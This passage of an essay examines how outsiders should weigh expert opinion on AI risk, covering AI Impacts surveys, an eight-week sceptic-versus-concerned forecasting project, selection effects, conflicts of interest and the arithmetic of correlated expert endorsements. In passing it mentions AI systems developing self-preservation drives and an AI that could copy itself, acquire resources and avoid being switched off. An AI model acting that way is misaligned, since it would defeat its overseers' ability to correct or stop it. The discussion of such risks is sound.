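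People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. This relationship is real but small, since the square of the correlation implies that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

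Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting it. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation by themselves, because they are both familiar with the terms and worried. Every average published for that group is consistent with seven people, so there seem to have been very few of them.

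Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the participants agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation, more than twice as many as knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. Forty-three per cent had at most heard of "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for adjusting a model to reduce its average error on the training data, though most of them presumably do this every week.

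The survey included a small experiment on whether reading a short passage about AI would change participants' minds. Some read a warning by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and others read an article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect a larger effect, though people can't learn much from five minutes of reading.

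How familiar researchers seem also depends on what counts as AI safety. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 and defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, trustworthy and likely to do what their operators intend. Only 3 per cent said they weren't familiar with it at all. But a researcher may know a lot about stopping a model from misreading road signs and nothing about the arguments over losing control of it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted by Field, similarly observes that a software developer isn't necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, but his professorship doesn't make that estimate more credible than those of professors who disagree.

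### Surveys of thousands of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. It writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals and asks nearly the same questions each time. It carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines beat people at every task | Even chance that machines could do every occupation | Median chance of extinction or something as bad |
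|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

In 2024 the two columns of dates were 56 years apart, though they ought to be nearly the same. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the researchers who ran it don't know why the gap exists.

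*Some survey results!* (Grace 2017) describes a more extreme case from the 2016 survey. Asked directly, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outdo people at every task within 20 years. Other researchers, who were asked to think first about particular occupations and then about all of them, gave a median of 0.01 per cent for the same 20 years, a thousand times lower.

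Even when the event is the same, the form of the question affects the forecast. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers in what year the chance of machines that can do every task would reach 50 per cent, and asked others for the chance of such machines by certain years. The first group's answers put the machines 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. So a newspaper report that "researchers expect human-level AI in 2042" depends partly on how AI Impacts combined the two sets of answers.

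Answers about extinction were steadier. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four slightly different ways, and the medians were all 5 or 10 per cent. Even the gap between 5 and 10 may mean little. People like round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once just over half of them say 10 or more, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* explains that the median was close to that dividing line. The same effect could partly explain the apparent doubling on one question, from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents answered at least 10 per cent in 2023, depending on the question, and 51 per cent did in 2024.

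A single median also doesn't show how much respondents differ. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, looked at the 2024 results as an outsider in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a post that carried an advertisement from Mechanize, an AI company. A quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more, some as high as 100. Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is a little too strong, since 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety. But respondents split almost evenly over whether faster progress, slower progress or the present pace would make them most optimistic.

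Some critics think worried people were more likely to answer the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he had declined to take part in 2023 because many of the questions took the point of view of people who expect disaster. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. The most useful check is the group who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to take the survey out of worry, and their median was also 5 per cent.

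This is a good answer to the critics, but it's also a reason not to be impressed by the number. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a subject isn't drawing on expertise when they put a probability on it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill.

The surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe. They show that many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, which people used to deny, but not that it is their main concern. In a different survey of more than 4,000 researchers, with a response rate of 4 per cent, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The AI Impacts surveys probably also include too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish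 less.

### Eight weeks of argument

If sceptics hold their view because nobody has explained the arguments to them, a long explanation should change their minds. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a test of this using adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what divides them. The institute paid 22 people, 11 concerned about AI and 11 sceptical, to spend eight weeks reading, talking to each other and revising their forecasts.

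The concerned group were all specialists in AI or its risks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and only two were specialists, so the project also compared people with subject knowledge against people with forecasting records. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 per cent. By the end, the medians were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent, still more than a 160-fold difference.

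The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most promising was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

The two groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would lead to extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. So a good part of the disagreement was about how soon things would go wrong and how badly. The organisers attributed most of the rest to differences in general outlook. The sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that people usually respond to danger in time. The concerned participants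 thought that building something more capable than humans was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise.

With 11 people on each side, all chosen because they disagreed, the exact figures don't mean much. But the sceptics had spent far longer on the arguments than most AI researchers have and still weren't convinced, so unfamiliarity with the arguments is a poor explanation for the whole disagreement. An outsider shouldn't assume that another essay would change the mind of a well-read sceptic or a well-read pessimist.

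### Who takes these jobs

People's opinions influence which jobs they take. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 machine learning researchers think AI could well kill everyone. If 20 per cent of them go into safety research, and 1 per cent of the other 9,000 do, the field gains 200 worried people and 90 unworried ones. Then 69 per cent of safety researchers would be worried, compared with 10 per cent of researchers in general, even if nobody had learned anything about the danger by joining.

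People who already worry about AI risk are more likely to become safety researchers. They may still be right, just as people who study malaria because they think it's a serious problem are right. But the share of safety researchers who are worried is weak evidence that studying the risk makes people worried. It would be more informative to know how many changed their minds after they started.

An audience can self-select in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event on AI at Harvard, attendees' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power was around 50 per cent. AI researchers had given 5 per cent on a very similar question in 2023.

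Surveys of "AI risk experts" select for people who kept working on the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, defined as people with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. Colleagues nominated some of them and others nominated themselves, but all had to meet a minimum level of experience or research. The definition is sensible because it picks people who have thought about the subject, but it would exclude a researcher who looked into AI risk for a month, decided it was overblown and went back to computer vision.

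Other kinds of selection favour optimists. People who expect AI to achieve very little are less likely to make a career of it, so surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are hopeful about what it can do, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. People who think building advanced AI is unacceptably dangerous will probably avoid the companies that build it, or leave them, as Coxon did. Those who stay either see less danger or think they can reduce it. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work lowered the risk.

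He said this in a series of interviews with current and former company staff by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that is itself worried about AI. According to a Czech report by SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers say openly that the interviewees aren't representative. They approached people they knew, those with something to say were more likely to take part, and safety teams were over-represented. Someone who watched all twelve interviews would learn how some insiders reason, but almost nothing about how many others agree.

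Hinton's and Bengio's worry about AI is harder to explain by selection, because neither entered the field out of fear of it. They became alarmed after decades of ordinary research, when their careers were well established and they didn't need a new cause. That makes their worry somewhat better evidence than that of a person who joined a safety group at 22. But these are only two famous cases, and newspapers have less reason to report on professors who read the same arguments and stayed calm.

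### What employers stand to gain

An AI company wants customers to think its products are safe. It may also want investors to think they are powerful, and saying they could end the world makes them sound powerful. So it's hard to say which opinions about AI risk would be suspiciously convenient for an employee to hold.

Researchers outside the large companies can also have a financial interest in their opinions. Bengio's nonprofit will raise money more easily if people think ordinary AI systems are dangerous. LeCun left Meta after years there to start a company developing an alternative to large language models, so he benefits if investors agree that those models are a dead end. Both men held their opinions before they founded these organisations, so money probably didn't produce those opinions, though it could make them harder to give up.

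In July 2026, company staff asked for slower AI development in "Pacing the Frontier". The request seems to go against their own interest, which suggests they mean it. Much of their pay may be in shares whose value depends on growth, and asking an employer to do less of its main work rarely helps an employee's prospects.

But a slowdown could also suit their firms. If everyone slows down together, the leading companies keep their lead and spend less on racing each other. Safety rules usually bring fixed costs, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The warning is also good publicity, and a company that promises to slow down when its rivals do doesn't have to change anything until then. Two months later, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for a slower pace, so the request was probably close to what at least some managers wanted.

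Irving, who has worked at two of these companies, thinks they exaggerate how much they need each other's agreement, since any of them could stop on its own. His point suggests how to choose between the two readings. An employee who says all companies should slow down together is asking their employer to give up very little until the others agree. Saying that their own company should cancel its next training run, whatever its competitors do, is much stronger evidence of sincerity, because the company would have to give up a great deal. Outsiders can usually tell which of these a person is asking for.

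Resigning is even more convincing, because the person gives up the job. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and it probably wasn't, since he accused both of his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Critics who resign can also gain attention. His post had 24 million views within about two days, though most people wouldn't expect that when they resign.

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told the Palisade interviewers that people were right to be suspicious of her, because an AI company pays her. That was honest of her, and listeners should be somewhat suspicious. But a financial interest is a reason to give someone's claims less weight, not to believe the opposite. Even completely sincere staff at AI companies can be wrong about a danger they have thought about every day for years.

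### What a signature commits someone to

The best-known public statement on AI risk is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* from 2023. It calls for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind.

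The Center for AI Safety kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. That worked, but it also made the signatures less informative. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and wants more research could sign it, as could someone who puts it at 90 per cent and wants to shut the companies down. Signing didn't oblige the executives to change any plan. Their signatures show that they were willing to call extinction a serious possibility in public, which was worth knowing in 2023. The signatures don't show what any of the signatories thought should happen next, and how much weight the number of signatories adds depends on whether they reached their views separately.

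A longer statement would be better evidence about each person who signed it, though probably far fewer people would sign it. If fifty researchers endorsed a particular limit on training and a date for it, a reader would learn what each of them thought on two strategic questions.

### Influential writers without credentials

Some of the people who have most influenced the debate have few formal qualifications. Yudkowsky didn't attend high school or university. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building advanced AI with anything like current methods will kill everyone. Chris Olah, whose early work on circuits Nanda admires, has no degree either.

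Olah's ability as a researcher is easy to judge because other researchers have read his papers, repeated the experiments and built on the results. A degree would have been evidence that he could do good research, but people now have the research itself, so his lack of a degree shouldn't count against him.

Yudkowsky's case is harder because his main claim can't be checked in that way. No university department examines people on how to control a system more capable than they are, so his opponents have no qualification in the subject either. Neither Hinton's doctorate nor LeCun's covers the question. It would be inconsistent to dismiss Yudkowsky's conclusion because he has no degree and accept LeCun's because he has several.

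But Yudkowsky's argument for that conclusion also contains claims about how training shapes a network, and qualifications matter more for those. To get a degree, a student spends years submitting work to people who know more and will say when it's wrong. Self-taught writers can get the same correction from colleagues or online critics, but they can also avoid it, and then they may never hear about an elementary mistake. If a writer with no training in machine learning claims that models remember their scores and try to beat them, and no specialist has checked the essay, a reader should trust the claim less than if it came from someone who trains models. Once two or three specialists have checked the essay, the writer's education hardly matters.

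A missing credential should also count against an essay when a reader has nothing else to go on. Somebody with 200 unread essays on AI and one afternoon has to filter them somehow, and qualifications are quick to look up. This filter will exclude a few good essays along with many bad ones. It stops being useful once the reader has read an essay properly or asked a specialist about it, because either gives better evidence than the author's education does.

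A writer who could easily have a technical claim checked but refuses is the most suspicious case. An outsider can test for this without knowing the subject by asking the writer which specialist has read the argument and what that person objected to. Someone who can name a critic and explain the objection fairly has probably had some of the correction a degree would have provided, while someone who says specialists are too biased to be worth asking probably hasn't. A professor who writes about what governments will do should have to answer the same questions about an expert on governments.

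## How much does agreement among experts add?

A reader who can't judge Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI may still be impressed that many other researchers share them. Goldman lists such agreement among the evidence that novices can use. But twenty experts who agree may be far better evidence than one, or no better, depending on how they came to agree.

### What one endorsement is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will do most scientific research by 2035, and then hears an expert endorse the claim. How far the reader should move depends on the likelihood ratio:

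likelihood ratio = chance that the expert endorses the claim if it is true ÷ chance that the expert endorses it if it is false

An expert's endorsement is evidence for a claim to the extent that the expert endorses true claims more often than false ones. If an expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67. An expert who endorses everything has a ratio of 1, so their endorsement is no evidence.

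Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. A 10 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and the reader multiplies these by the likelihood ratio:

(1 ÷ 9) × 2.67 ≈ 0.30

Odds of 0.30 to 1 are a probability of 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or 23 per cent. If a second, equally good expert has reached the same conclusion independently, the reader multiplies the odds by 2.67 again. If the second expert copied the first, the reader should leave the odds at 0.30 to 1.

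| Number of endorsements | If all are independent | If all copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 44% | 23% |
| 3 | 68% | 23% |
| 5 | 94% | 23% |

Twenty independent endorsements of a forecast about AI would make the odds about 37 million to one in its favour. Nobody should be that sure of a forecast just because twenty sensible people believe it, so real experts must usually be far from independent.

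### When a second believer adds nothing

Goldman proves the result in the last column. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If X is the guru and Y is a follower, the likelihood ratio for both endorsements together is X's own ratio multiplied by:

chance that Y endorses the claim if X does and it is true ÷ chance that Y endorses the claim if X does and it is false

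A blind follower, Y, agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so both chances of agreement are 1 and the reader multiplies the odds that X is right by 1, which leaves them unchanged. The same happens if Y follows X only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, as long as Y is equally likely to agree when X is right and when X is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Blind followers are as reliable as X because they hold the same beliefs, but someone who has already heard X learns nothing from them.

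A second expert's agreement with a first adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. That could be the case if the second expert ran a separate experiment, or if they started from the first expert's argument, looked for mistakes the first had missed, and agreed after finding none.

Agreement can be valuable evidence even when it comes from checking someone else's work. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam but has a 50 per cent chance of finding and correcting any mistake in it. If he never spoils a correct answer, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. In the example above, that would take the reader from 23 to 37 per cent. A checker who caught more than five mistakes in eight would add more than another independent expert. But Barnett notes that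 Chad's agreement adds nothing if he always keeps Beth's answer.

A small independent group can therefore outweigh a large dependent one. Suppose ten people endorse the claim because one expert does, and two other experts independently reject it. If experts reject whatever they don't endorse, each rejection has a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.7. The reader's probability should then fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, although the count is ten to two in favour. Goldman's own example is that he wouldn't side with scientific creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he thinks they depend more on their leaders.

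The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people who know nothing about how the experts are connected may assume that they are independent, and so judge a view by how many experts hold it. Goldman replied that experts in the same field are very often influenced by the same colleagues, even if they haven't influenced each other. He seems right, especially about a field as small as AI safety, where most people have read the same few essays.

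### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, because followers may know little about a subject but be good at telling who does. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, recount his example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know her record believe her when she says tomorrow will be cold, their trust is a further reason to believe her, even though none of them could have made the forecast. Coady thinks Goldman's proof is wrong to treat the probabilities as fixed, because learning that such people believe the forecaster can change how much it is reasonable to trust her.

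Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the objection persuasive. Alexandra thinks climate scientists can tell who in their field is competent, so a lay person has good reason to side with them even if most of them accept human-caused warming on the word of a few colleagues.

Coady is right that this kind of trust can be evidence, but its value is limited by the reliability of the trusted expert. Suppose the reader thinks the expert who made the claim about 2035 is equally likely to be as good as described above or to be guessing. If she is guessing, she endorses half of all claims, true or false. Her endorsement then takes the reader from 10 per cent to only 15. If a follower who can reliably spot guessers adopts her opinion, the reader learns that she is good and should move to 23 per cent. More followers can't raise this figure, because 23 per cent is where her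 endorsement takes a reader who already knows she is good.

Goldman's formula gives the same answer. A follower who copies only competent experts is more likely to copy a true opinion than a false one, and so isn't a non-discriminating reflector from the reader's point of view. Barnett adds that the evidence comes from the follower's judgement of the expert, not from the agreement. If Chad finds out that Beth is good at logic and then misses the exam because he is ill, his opinion of her is as useful as his copied answer would have been. So Coady has pointed out a real source of evidence, but it doesn't refute the claim that pure copying adds nothing.

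The objection is also weaker in AI strategy than in weather forecasting. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions every day, but someone who adopts a researcher's date for human-level AI has seldom seen many of that researcher's forecasts come true. Often they chose the researcher because their friends had, so the reader has to ask whether the friends judged independently.

### Agreement without contact

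Experts' judgments can be dependent even if the experts have never met. Barnett imagines two methods for telling the sex of a chicken, one based on how it moves its head and the other on how it struts. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. Dawn uses the head method and decides that a chicken is female. Millions of other people, who may all have discovered the strut method separately, use it and decide that the same chicken is male. A bystander should still think the chicken is equally likely to be male or female, because the millions have all repeated the same test.

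If forecasters extrapolate the same graph of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and that graph is misleading, they will all be wrong, however many of them there are and however carefully each one works.

Barnett's test is whether someone could have predicted, before hearing either opinion, that the two people would agree. Competent people will agree to some extent anyway, since two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time. Two people are completely dependent if knowing one's opinion makes the other's certain. They are completely independent if, once the truth is known, learning one's opinion doesn't help to predict the other's.

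An opinion can be hard to predict and still add no evidence about the question. Suppose Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. Someone who already knows Beth's answer learns only about the die roll from Chad's.

Even a very accurate person may add nothing to what others have already said. Suppose a student asks three friends, who have worked independently and are each right five times in six, and adopts the majority answer. She will be right about 93 per cent of the time, more often than any of them, but someone who has already heard the three friends learns nothing from her. Similarly, a person who has read every published AI timeline and taken the average may be an excellent source for a reader with time for only one, but shouldn't count as an extra expert alongside the forecasters they read.

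Experts with different training are more likely to notice different mistakes. *Value of independence between experts* argues that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis. If five machine learning researchers expect AI to run its own research by 2035, agreement from an economist and a chip engineer who have checked the forecast probably adds more than agreement from two more machine learning researchers. The economist and the engineer could have found a mistake about investment or chip supply that the other five would miss.

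### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

Most experts are only partly independent of each other. When they estimate a number, such as a date, part of each expert's error is their own and part is shared by everyone, perhaps because they used the same data. Averaging many estimates cancels most of the individual errors but leaves the shared error unchanged.

Suppose each expert's error has variance *v* (roughly, the average squared error) and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is:

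*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

With independent experts it would be *v* divided by their number. So the number of independent experts who would do as well as these *n* experts is:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Any number of experts |
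|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | at most 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | at most 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | at most 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | at most 1.1 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is *r*, a group of any size counts for at most 1 ÷ *r* independent experts, so recruiting more people soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.3, even the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey would count for only about 3.3 independent experts.

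Adding one more like-minded expert to the twenty raises the effective number from 1.905 to 1.909. Adding an equally accurate expert whose errors are independent of theirs would raise it to 2.9, provided the reader gives that expert about a third of the total weight. If the reader averages all 21 estimates equally, the effective number is only 2.1. Grouping experts whose errors are related before averaging is therefore better than giving every expert the same weight.

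The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated with one another, and it applies to estimates rather than yes-or-no endorsements. As a rough guide, though, 1.9 independent endorsements would raise the reader's probability in the earlier example from 10 per cent to about 42 per cent, well short of near-certainty.

Nobody knows how correlated experts' errors are on questions of AI strategy, but the correlation is unlikely to be close to zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave low probabilities to all four of the AI results that later happened. Averaging the two groups' forecasts couldn't have corrected an error that both had made.

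### Whom people deferred to in 2022

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI safety, ranked up to three people they deferred to on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had published the 2020 estimate of when AI would transform the world. Each was named at least twice as often as anyone else.

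Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each came up about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

The organisers then grouped sources whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report in one group, and Yudkowsky and MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, in another. Kokotajlo and the respondents' own views each formed a separate group, and everyone else went into a fifth. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano might have thought they were consulting three experts. If those experts' errors had a correlation of 0.7, the three together would provide only as much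 information as 1.25 experts with independent errors.

Anyone could answer the survey, so the respondents may not be typical even of the two websites' users. The organisers didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name, or define how much thought makes an opinion someone's own. Comments under the results suggest that some respondents may have claimed a view of their own because it sounds impressive, and that some of the less popular sources may have been deferring to the popular ones. If either is true, people relied on fewer sources than the survey suggests.

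The same question would probably produce a different ranking today, because Kokotajlo has since published *AI 2027* and several years of faster progress have followed Cotra's report.

### Counting the same opinion twice

The organisers had advertised the survey in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022). The essay suggests that far more people report AI timelines than have worked out their own, and that people may be treating each other's opinions as independent when they all come from the same ten or so people.

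Suppose Nadia and Owen each work out when AI will do most research. Nadia's answer is 2032 and Owen's is 2050. Eight of Nadia's colleagues adopt her date without saying so. A civil servant who asks all ten people hears "2032" nine times and "2050" once, for an average of about 2034. If she asks where each date came from, she finds only two original estimates, which average 2041.

Nadia may also be misled. She hears eight colleagues give the same date she does and becomes more confident, though none has evidence she lacks. If they notice her new confidence and become more confident too, the whole group can end up certain of a date that only one person estimated.

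A commenter on the essay recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen people told them AI would soon reach a certain threshold, though the commenter has forgotten which. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who said that others they knew were saying it too and that it came from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but hearing the forecast from a dozen people gave a listener no more reason to believe it than hearing it from him alone would have.

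The essay recommends that people say whom they are deferring to and ask others how they reached their views. Someone might explain that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but haven't checked the model's assumptions. Someone else might say that they just follow Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. People can also say that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. Any of these is more useful to a listener than an unexplained "2040".

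People who have thought about the question can also report their independent impression, which is what they would believe if they gave no weight to what others believe. They should usually act on a view that takes other people's opinions into account, but someone combining several experts' views needs the independent impressions. Hinton has given both. His own estimate is above 50 per cent, but he usually says 10 to 20 per cent out of respect for other people's views. Averaging the lower figure with those people's estimates would count their views twice.

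Independent impressions are not fully independent of each other. As another comment points out, a person can form one after being convinced by someone else's argument. Two people convinced by the same essay can both honestly report independent impressions that contain the same mistake.

People can also defer without realising it. When an expert says that AI is ten years away and gives technical reasons, listeners may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the expert. Listeners can test this by asking whether they would have noticed an error in one of the reasons. If not, they should tell others that they are deferring.

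Some people instead move away from whatever a disliked expert says. One commenter suggests that when Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, argues that these methods can't lead to human-level AI, some people in AI safety may react by expecting it even sooner. Barnett would count a person who always contradicts someone else as completely dependent on them, since you can predict one opinion from the other.

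### What an outsider can find out about independence

An outsider can look up many of the links between experts, but will rarely learn how much influence passed along them.

| Possible link | What an outsider can often look up | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Where each person works and has worked | Whether colleagues challenge one another or just agree |
| Model or data | The calculation or graph behind a published forecast | Whether someone chose it because it gave the answer they expected |
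| Co-authors | The names on a paper and in its acknowledgements | Who persuaded whom |
| Funder | Grants and donors that an organisation discloses | Whether the funder picked people who already agreed |

A link between experts doesn't show that they copied each other. Co-authors may have worked together because they disagreed, as in the eight-week project that brought together AI sceptics and people worried about AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share a prize and a research tradition, but LeCun rejects the other two's view of the danger, so their shared background can't fully explain why Hinton and Bengio agree.

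Experts with no visible link to each other may still not be independent. Two researchers in different countries may have read the same book at 19 and chosen their careers because of it. Levy would say that only an expert can judge how much such influences matter, and he is probably right about many of these influences.

Checking dates can help and requires no expertise. A forecast published before a well-known report can't have been copied from it. A civil servant can also ask a researcher who agrees with Nadia which part of her argument they reject. Someone who accepts her conclusion but thinks she overestimated the supply of chips has probably examined the argument, and might have mentioned a worse mistake if they had found one. A researcher who can't name any weakness may just be repeating her argument.

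If the civil servant still can't tell how closely three experts are linked, she can work out the probability for both extremes. In the earlier example, their endorsements justify a probability of 23 per cent if two of them copied the third, and 68 per cent if none of them did. She needs to know who copied whom only if her advice to the minister would differ between those figures, and in that case she should find out before she looks for a fourth expert.

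## Should readers adopt an expert's view or weigh it against their own?

A reader who has found an expert worth trusting still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. Suppose the civil servant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will escape human control, and a researcher she trusts tells her it is 40 per cent. She could adopt the researcher's figure, or she could combine his or her opinion with the reasons that led her to 10 per cent and probably end up somewhere in between. Philosophers call it preemption when an expert's view replaces a person's own reasons. On the rival total-evidence view, the person should weigh the expert's opinion with the rest of their evidence.

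### Replacing your own reasons

Linda Zagzebski's 2012 defence of preemption, the best-known one, adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the light is red. He may also be in a hurry or worried about a fine, but he doesn't base his decision on these things. In the same way, someone who accepts an expert's authority still has their own reasons but doesn't use them to decide what to believe. Zagzebski thinks a person is justified in doing this if they have judged, as carefully as they can, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the expert than by working it out themselves.

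Raz's main argument is that weighing an expert's view against their own makes people less accurate. Suppose an expert is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and a reader on 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on about 34 questions in every 100, and the expert is right on 27 of those. If the reader always adopts the expert's answer, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets about 80 right.

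Zagzebski also cites experiments with a light that flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to predict green every time, so they are right on 75 per cent of the flashes. People tend to predict green only 75 per cent of the time, so they are right on about 62 per cent (0.75² + 0.25²).

Weighing is especially risky for people whose judgement is biased, because they have to use that judgement to do the weighing. Before criticising the view, Lackey gives the example of someone who knows she is bad at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is very good at it. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own, she may wrongly reject it. An employee with shares in an AI company might dismiss a warning about its products in the same way.

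### Experts as advisers

Lackey rejects preemption. Her first objection is that it makes the beliefs of cults and white supremacists rational. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conclude, after honest reflection, that the group's leaders are the best guide to the truth, because they are reflecting with beliefs the group taught them. This is close to Nguyen's runaway echo chamber.

She also thinks preemption leaves people unable to reject absurd claims. Zagzebski replies that if a doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient would trust the doctor less than their own belief that this is too many. But the patient would then be comparing the doctor's word with what they already know, which looks very much like weighing the two.

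Against Raz's argument, Lackey points out that some policies do better than always following the expert. In the example above, the expert gets 10 questions in 100 wrong. If the reader knows for certain that two of those answers are wrong, perhaps because she has read the document the expert is misquoting, she can overrule the expert on both and score 92. She could also treat the expert's opinion as evidence strong enough to always outweigh her own, and would then score 90 without replacing any of her reasons.

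By this arithmetic, overruling the expert on a yes-or-no question makes sense only in the kinds of disagreement where you would be right more than half the time. The reader in the example is right in only 7 of 34 disagreements, about 21 per cent, so she should usually defer. Lackey is right that there are exceptions, but most people probably make too many. In the chess experiment, the weaker players lost more than the stronger ones by sticking to their first opinion.

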